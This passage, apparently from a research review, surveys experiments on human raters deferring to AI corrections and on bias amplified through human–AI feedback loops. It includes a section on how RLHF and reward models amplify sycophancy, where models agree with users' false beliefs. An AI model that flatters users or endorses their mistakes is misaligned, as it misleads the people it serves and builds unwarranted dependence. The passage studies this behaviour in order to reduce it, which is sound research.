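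*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used the same order with real AI analyses. Its 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The models were right in 65% of the trials, so participants would have scored higher by copying every answer.

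Participants were selective about copying the model. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one 36.4% of the time if the model was right and 17.4% of the time if it was wrong. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time if the model was right and 10.3% of the time if it was wrong. Averaged over the eight models, switches from right to wrong happened in 2.8% of all trials.

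When participants explained their changes, the most common theme was deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source, found in 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers coded. Participants wrote these explanations after learning the right answers, so hindsight may have influenced them. The experiment also did not test participants unaided after the analyses.

### Harsh and generous scores

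Teachers in Greece followed a wrong score more closely when it was too harsh and attributed to an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one.

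| Suggested score | Average error, colleague's score | Average error, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With harsh scores, the AI label made teachers' errors larger. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, based on the statistically adjusted difference, while the raw averages differ by 14%. With generous scores, they detected no effect of the label, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Still, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous scores.

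The suggested number may have mattered more than its source. The suggested score of 5 was always 3 points from the fair score, and teachers' scores were 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score on average. If all of that error was towards the 5, teachers moved roughly 50 to 60% of the way from the fair score to the suggestion, even though they only had to count the right answers. But no teacher graded without seeing a suggested score, so some of the error may come from ordinary differences in how teachers grade.

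It is less clear why a harsh AI would persuade teachers more than a harsh colleague. The researchers' analysis suggests that teachers' belief in the AI's competence played a role. But the researchers asked about competence after the grading, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, so that explanation is hard to accept. Teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology appeared to defer most to the harsh AI, although the researchers advise caution about comparing these groups.

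Unlike the teachers, the managers discussed earlier tended to avoid an algorithm's low ratings. But a rater of AI outputs has no employee to face, so her situation is closer to the teachers'. She might therefore resist an AI that marks long answers too harshly less than she would resist a supervisor who made the same mistake. However, the teachers saw the 5 before giving any score of their own, while a rater in the loop has already given one and may want to defend it.

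### When disagreeing takes more effort

Raters also respond to how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had planted the errors themselves and varied three things at random:

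- Some participants had to type the right figure whenever they flagged an error, and others only had to flag it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The bonus and the first three figures made no meaningful difference, but having to type a correction did. Participants who had to type one flagged fewer figures and let more of the AI's errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The two groups did not differ once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. Like the tennis officials, participants who had to type corrections had become more prone to one kind of mistake and less prone to the other.

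In the proposed loop, a rater might be able to accept the AI's score with one click but have to write a justification to keep her own. The experiment suggests that she would then accept more corrections, including wrong ones. Requiring the same effort for either choice would avoid this.

The kind of error also mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which emissions count. People who check an AI's corrections may likewise notice a misquoted sentence but miss that the AI has misunderstood the rating guidelines.

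Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation, and the more sceptical half of them were more accurate. They missed fewer of the AI's errors but rejected more correct figures. Because scepticism was not randomly assigned, something else about these people may explain the result.

The mix of items also favoured the sceptics. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Suppose a sceptic flags 70% of wrong figures and 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast flags 60% and 20%. The sceptic judges 70% of figures correctly whatever the mix. The enthusiast judges 69% correctly when four in seven are wrong, but 78% when only one in ten is wrong. A developer who hired sceptics to check a mostly accurate AI could therefore end up with worse data.

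### A number, a reason, a pattern or a second look

A correction can do almost all of the rater's work for her or almost none of it.

| What the rater sees | What she still has to do | What happens if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This answer deserves a 5." | Nothing | She may enter a wrong score |
| "The date in the second paragraph is invented." | Check the date | She can find the mistake, if she checks |
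| "You give padded answers 1 point more than concise ones." | Decide which answers are padded | She may misjudge many later answers |
| "Please look at this answer again." | Judge it again | She may doubt a rating that was right |

The best evidence on the first two forms comes from people rating AI outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web for evidence and reached its own verdict. The researchers tested ten versions of its help, each with a different group of raters.

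The study focused mainly on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of unaided raters. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence helped them when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the assistant rated the high-confidence sentences and raters with this evidence rated the rest, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone.

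An explanation is therefore not always safer feedback than a number. If it gives reasons for a verdict, the rater can adopt both the reasons and the verdict, whereas she has to decide for herself what a quoted passage proves. These raters had the assistant's material while forming their first judgement, so the results may differ for corrections that arrive afterwards.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions the model was unsure about, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. One would expect this result if people mostly adopted good suggestions without getting better at spotting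 bad ones.

Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people mainly about the parts on which the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

Evidence helps raters only if they look at it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One who distrusted it explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Raters who tend to copy an AI are therefore also less likely to check the evidence that could stop them from copying it.

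Raters can't copy a pattern over many past ratings in the same way, because it doesn't contain the score for the next answer. But, as described earlier, people learn little from their own weights unless they also know the right ones. A prompt to reconsider passes on no AI error, but it can't supply a fact that the rater doesn't know. In the medical experiment, 17.4% of wrong answers became right after an analysis whose own answer was wrong, which hints that a second look has some value. Those analyses may still have included useful facts, though, and nobody reconsidered without an analysis, so the benefit of the second look alone is unknown.

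### What remains when the AI is gone

Several experiments from 2026 tested people after taking away their AI assistance. None involved rating, but they show how easily assisted performance can be mistaken for skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people had an AI's help in one round of a board game and 100 played that round without it. Those with help finished the round with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without. In the rounds that both groups played unassisted, the difference was 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09), and even the top of that interval is only about a fifth of the 5.8-disc difference in the assisted round.

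Help can also leave people worse off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that gave the answer on request. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it then did worse than the control group and were less persistent.

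Even experts may lose skill when they rely on AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after months of working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths when they examined patients without it. A rater who spends months approving corrected scores could lose some of her own judgement in the same way, and the loss would not show in her ratings until the corrections were turned off.

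The most encouraging result also comes from Maier and colleagues, who ran a preregistered study of fraction arithmetic with 704 people. Most of them practised with an AI assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request, and then everyone took a test without AI. Between practice problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned more points for using less help.

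The feedback reduced requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved scores on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). An odds ratio of 1.51 would raise a 50% chance of getting a test problem right to about 60%. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

A version for raters might read, "You accepted the AI's score on 18 of the last 20 answers, usually within five seconds." This would describe how the rater uses the corrections, whereas the feedback in the proposed loop describes her bias. The experiment provides no direct evidence about feedback on bias. It also combined a description of past behaviour with a prompt to reflect, so we can't tell which of them worked. Fractions also have right answers that a learner can practise towards, which many ratings do not.

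Raters also need to find out how good the corrections are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback after each conversation with an AI adviser came to rely differently on helpful and unhelpful advisers. In a second experiment without that feedback, participants' reliance did not change, no matter how often they had interacted with the adviser. Raters who see hundreds of corrections but never learn which were wrong may likewise fail to adjust how much they rely on them. Gold-standard items could help raters judge the corrections, if the developer shows the known answer beside the AI's correction.

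The right amount of help also changes as raters improve. As raters in the Google DeepMind experiments became more accurate with practice, the evidence that had helped them at first stopped helping, and displays that included the AI's own judgements made them less accurate. A developer who tested a display only on new raters would miss when it began to make them less accurate.

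## Can the loop entrench the biases of the raters who supply the training signal?

An AI trained on human ratings to judge answers has probably learned some of the raters' shared biases. If its corrections to raters reflect those biases, and the raters' new ratings train the next AI, each round could strengthen the biases. A laboratory experiment with pictures of faces has shown one round of such a loop. For RLHF, there is evidence about parts of the loop but not the whole.

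### How a small bias became a large one

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. This bias was largest at the start and shrank as they went on, even though nobody corrected them.

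The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65.3% of them as "more sad", so its bias was five times as large as the one in its training data. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on other sets of labels:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Bias of the trained network (points) |
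|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, with "sad" slightly more common | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The noisier the labels, the more the network enlarged the bias. Training pushes a network to match as many labels as possible. When the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", the network does best by always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. When the labels are accurate, the network can predict them from the faces, and favouring "sad" would only cause mistakes.

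*Data Feedback Loops* (2023) found that how much a model amplifies bias depends closely on whether its outputs behave like samples from its training data. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers, a model that imitates a randomly chosen rater will pick the longer one 60% of the time, while a model that always gives the most likely verdict will pick it every time.

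### What people learned from the network

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time.

Their first answers also changed. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials with the network to 61.4% in the last 50. People gave these answers before seeing the network's classification of the array, so anchoring on it can't explain the rise. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces. By the end, they had taken on about three-quarters of that bias.

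For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. They showed 50 participants the original answers to 100 arrays, then had them judge new arrays alone. These participants answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 53.1% in the original answers, so people passed the bias on without enlarging it. New participants then worked with these human answers just as others had with the network's. The researchers also ran two groups with false labels, telling one that the network was a person and the other that the people were an AI. Each group had 50 participants.

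| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | Averaged 51.5%, with no clear rise |

The network's answers had a stronger bias and less scatter than people's, which probably made the pattern easier to learn. The label also mattered, because participants who saw the same network's answers learned less of its bias when they thought the answers came from a person. This complicates the finding, described earlier, that people see more bias in their own ratings when they believe an algorithm produced them. Labeling feedback as AI-generated may make raters more willing to accept a correction, but it could also help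 the AI's own errors spread.

### When the AI was accurate

A second experiment compared good and bad advice. In each trial, 120 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms, whose order varied. One algorithm was always right. Another overestimated by 25 points on average. The third made random errors that were as large on average as the biased one's. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

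| Participants' own estimates | Average bias (points) | Average size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any algorithm | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

The accurate algorithm reduced participants' errors by about 10%. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, because errors fell significantly less with the other two algorithms. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm, errors fell by 3.55 points. This is the most encouraging result for the proposed feedback loop, since people improved without being able to copy the algorithm's answers. But the accurate algorithm gave the true answer every time, which no correcting AI can do for open-ended outputs.

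With the biased algorithm, participants' average bias more than quadrupled, but their average error did not rise. Individual estimates were already off by about 15 points in either direction, so a 2-point shift barely changed the average error. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift. It would matter more in ratings averaged over many people, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not a shared bias. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their bias averaged about 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block.

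Participants did not notice how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate one had influenced them the most, and rated the influence of the biased and noisy ones about equally. By the researchers' measures, the biased algorithm increased people's bias by as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy. Asking raters whether the corrections have affected their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal any distortion.

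People can also pick up a bias from an AI's outputs without receiving any verdicts. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. Before and after viewing some of these images, participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Raters who read thousands of padded or flattering answers might likewise come to see them as normal, even without corrections.

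These experiments have important limits. The faces and dots were on screen so briefly that participants had to rely on impressions, whereas a person rating an AI's answer can reread it. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the acquired bias lasted. They also did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so the idea that the bias would keep growing with each round is an extrapolation. They replicated several of their own findings in follow-up experiments, but a limited search found no direct replication by another laboratory and no published critique.

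In a related study, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), simulated AI recommendations also strengthened people's gender stereotypes when the recommendations matched them, and reversed the pattern when the recommendations contradicted them. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with about twice as many people. But participants saw the recommendations while deciding, so they may only have followed them.

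### Errors that remain when the AI is switched off

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. Its recommendation was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and right otherwise. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

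Among the 175 students in the first experiment, those told nothing about the AI's reliability misjudged 29% of the critical samples while the AI was on and 19% after it was turned off. With it off, they misjudged only 3% of the samples with the opposite proportions, on which the AI had been right. Students told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged fewer critical samples, 13% with the AI and 7% without it, but the difference between the groups after the AI was turned off was not statistically significant.

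A second experiment gave some of its 198 participants a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the unaided phase, people who had read the warning misjudged 13–14% of the critical samples, compared with 24–31% for people who had not. But when people judged ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the warning had no detectable effect on how often their answers matched the AI's bias. In a third experiment, with 243 people, those who had read the warning and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who never had its help.

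These results show a bias can persist for at least a few minutes after the corrections stop. The participants saw the AI's verdict while they were judging, so the proposed loop, in which raters judge first, may be safer in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that how much people over-rely on automated systems varies with the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

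### A simple model of repeated rounds

None of these experiments ran the loop for many rounds. The illustrative model below can help show what would determine whether the loop entrenches raters' biases, but it is not a forecast.

A rater's bias consists of a shared part, b, and an individual part, d, which averages zero over the pool. The AI learns the shared part from the pool's ratings and multiplies it by g, the amplification. The developer can also give the AI an independent reference standard, such as an answer key, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. If that standard is unbiased, the bias in the AI's verdicts is (1 − λ)·g·b. In each round, raters move a fraction w of the way towards the AI's verdicts, and the developer retrains the AI on their new ratings:

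new b = b · (1 − w + w(1 − λ)g)

new d = d · (1 − w)

In the table, the shared bias starts at 0.5 points and the rater's individual bias at 1 point, with w = 0.4 and g = 1.2.

| Round | Shared bias, no independent standard (λ = 0) | Shared bias, half weight on the standard (λ = 0.5) | Rater's individual bias, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
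| 5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The shared bias more than doubles in ten rounds without an independent standard, but nearly disappears with one. Disagreement among the raters almost vanishes in both cases, so a developer can't use agreement to tell whether bias has fallen.

The accuracy of individual raters could be misleading too. If the individual biases in the pool have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared bias of one rater starts at 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Without an independent standard, it falls to 0.44 by the third round because the raters become more alike, then rises to 1.17 by the tenth as the shared bias grows. A developer who stopped checking after three rounds would report a large improvement. But averaging over many raters would have removed the individual biases and left the shared one, so the averaged ratings get worse from the first round.

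The shared bias shrinks if (1 − λ)g is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. How far raters move in each round affects only the speed of the change. For the bias to shrink when g = 1.2, the independent standard needs a weight, λ, of more than 17%. When g = 5, as in the experiment with faces, it needs a weight of more than 80%.

The amplification for a real correcting AI is unknown and probably differs between biases. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) found that language models showed a stronger bias than people when judging competence from faces, although their instructions told them to follow their instincts when unsure. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models generally exaggerate human biases and develop some that are absent from their training data, such as a preference for AI-written text. The equations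 leave out such new biases.

The bias can keep growing only because the developer keeps retraining the AI. If the developer trains it once on the original ratings and then leaves it unchanged, its verdicts keep a bias of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the raters' shared bias can't rise above that. The independent standard may also be biased. If it errs by 0.2 points in the same direction as the raters, the shared bias in the second column settles at 0.25 instead of zero, slightly above the standard's own error because the AI still amplifies the raters' bias.

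Real raters would not move by a constant 40% per round. In the experiment with dots, participants picked up about 8% of the biased algorithm's error after 30 trials, compared with three-quarters after 300 trials with faces.

### How flattery gets from raters to a model

In RLHF, a reward model usually learns from the ratings, and optimising against that reward model amplifies bias a second time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both stages for one bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

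In an idealised version of optimisation, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 0.5 more than every answer that corrects the user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A language model that originally agreed with the user in 30% of its answers would do so in 41% of them at β = 1 and in 76% at β = 4. Stronger optimisation therefore increases agreement with the user even when the raters' preference stays the same.

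Actual reward scores vary within each type of answer, and at high β a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the effect. Optimisation also has few agreeing answers to promote if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief.

Counting how many pairs lean towards flattery isn't enough to predict which way the reward model will lean. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, what matters is the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in four-fifths of the pairs, but only 5% of the time in the rest, the average is

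0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.26

and the reward model will favour correction on average, even though raters leaned towards flattery in most pairs.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others.

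So optimisation doesn't always increase flattery, and the reward models favoured correction on most questions. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it did not show that their preference for agreement came from raters. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026), a separate study published in *Science* in 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattering answers increased users' trust in an AI and their preference for it.

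A correcting AI could connect these stages into a loop. Suppose a developer used one of these reward models to correct ratings. When raters rightly preferred the answer that corrected the user, the model would tend to move their ratings towards the answer that agreed with the user on up to 40% of such questions. Raters who accepted those corrections would give the next reward model more training data that favours flattery. Replacing the reward model with a general-purpose language model might not help, because developers train many of those with RLHF too.

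The same could happen with length, if the reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of quality. But Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement, and the amplification could be quite different for length. The reward models described at the start also favoured some features that people, on average, slightly disliked. A correcting AI built on those models would introduce a bias that raters never had.

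### Quick choices train more biased algorithms

How raters work can affect how much bias the AI learns. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly attached names to real reviews so that only some recommenders appeared to share the participant's race and gender. In half of the conditions, participants were rushed, with 5 minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. In the rest, they had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

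Rushed participants chose a film 3.1 percentage points more often when its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

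In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the researchers detected no significant favouritism in either rushed or unhurried choices. Algorithms trained on the rushed choices still ranked own-group films 3.3 places higher, and those trained on the unhurried choices ranked them 1.9 places higher. An algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the scatter that can hide a small bias. Ranking then turns a small difference in predicted choices into a difference of several places. A developer could therefore find no significant bias in a set of ratings and still train a biased model on it.

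The team also examined Facebook, where the News Feed learns largely from quick reactions to posts, while friend recommendations depend on a slower decision. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than the users' stated interest in those posts justified. The researchers found no such bias in friend recommendations, which they checked for 436 users. In India, they found the same difference between the two algorithms when they looked at bias between Hindus and Muslims. The algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about speed than the film experiment.

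None of these people were rating AI outputs. But a project that pays raters by the item encourages quick judgements, and features such as length are easier to notice quickly than factual errors. A correction that raters can accept with one click might make the problem worse, while one that makes them stop and think could reduce it. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue that algorithms could act as "thought partners" and help people reach judgements they would stand by after reflection.

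### Safeguards and their costs

A developer can randomly assign some raters never to see corrections and compare their ratings with everyone else's. If the two groups' ratings diverge, the corrections are changing people's judgements. Small changes take a lot of data to detect. If uncorrected raters choose the padded answer in 60% of test pairs and corrected raters in 65%, the developer needs about 1,470 judgements from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person supplies many of them. The uncorrected group also misses any benefit of the feedback. And the comparison can't reveal a bias that both groups share, including any they pick up from reading the same models' outputs.

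Finding such a bias requires a reference standard from outside the loop. Expert panels are expensive and have their own biases, and answer keys exist only for some questions. A developer with a limited budget may also be tempted to use the standard only for testing. In the model above, testing would show that the shared bias was growing, but the bias would shrink only if the standard also had some weight in the corrections.

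Testing raters without the AI's help shows what they have absorbed. Vicente and Matute's design is a useful template because it tested people on samples the AI got wrong, similar samples it got right, and ambiguous ones, and compared them with people who had never had the AI's help. To apply this design to AI ratings, the developer would need to know where the correcting AI goes wrong, which again requires an independent standard. The tests also take time, during which raters get no feedback.

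The developer should also measure each bias separately from accuracy. The pairs of padded and concise answers described earlier would work for length bias. But the developer can test only for biases that somebody has thought of, and each one needs its own test items. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but make real changes harder to detect.

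Some precautions cost less. Keeping the original ratings and training the correcting AI only on those would stop its errors from compounding, though the AI would gradually become outdated as models and tasks change. Warning raters that the AI makes mistakes takes one sentence, but it gave only partial protection in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Giving raters more time per item might reduce the bias in the data, but the same money would buy fewer ratings. Averaging several ratings of each item would not remove the bias that raters share, but the experiment with faces suggests that a model trained on less noisy labels might amplify that bias less.

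Developers can also adjust the reward model instead of correcting the raters. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from making a model more sycophantic. They did not test the penalty in training, and it requires reliable detection of answers that endorse a false belief. Endorsement can be as subtle as the choice of which facts to mention, and strong optimisation may produce forms of flattery that the detector misses.
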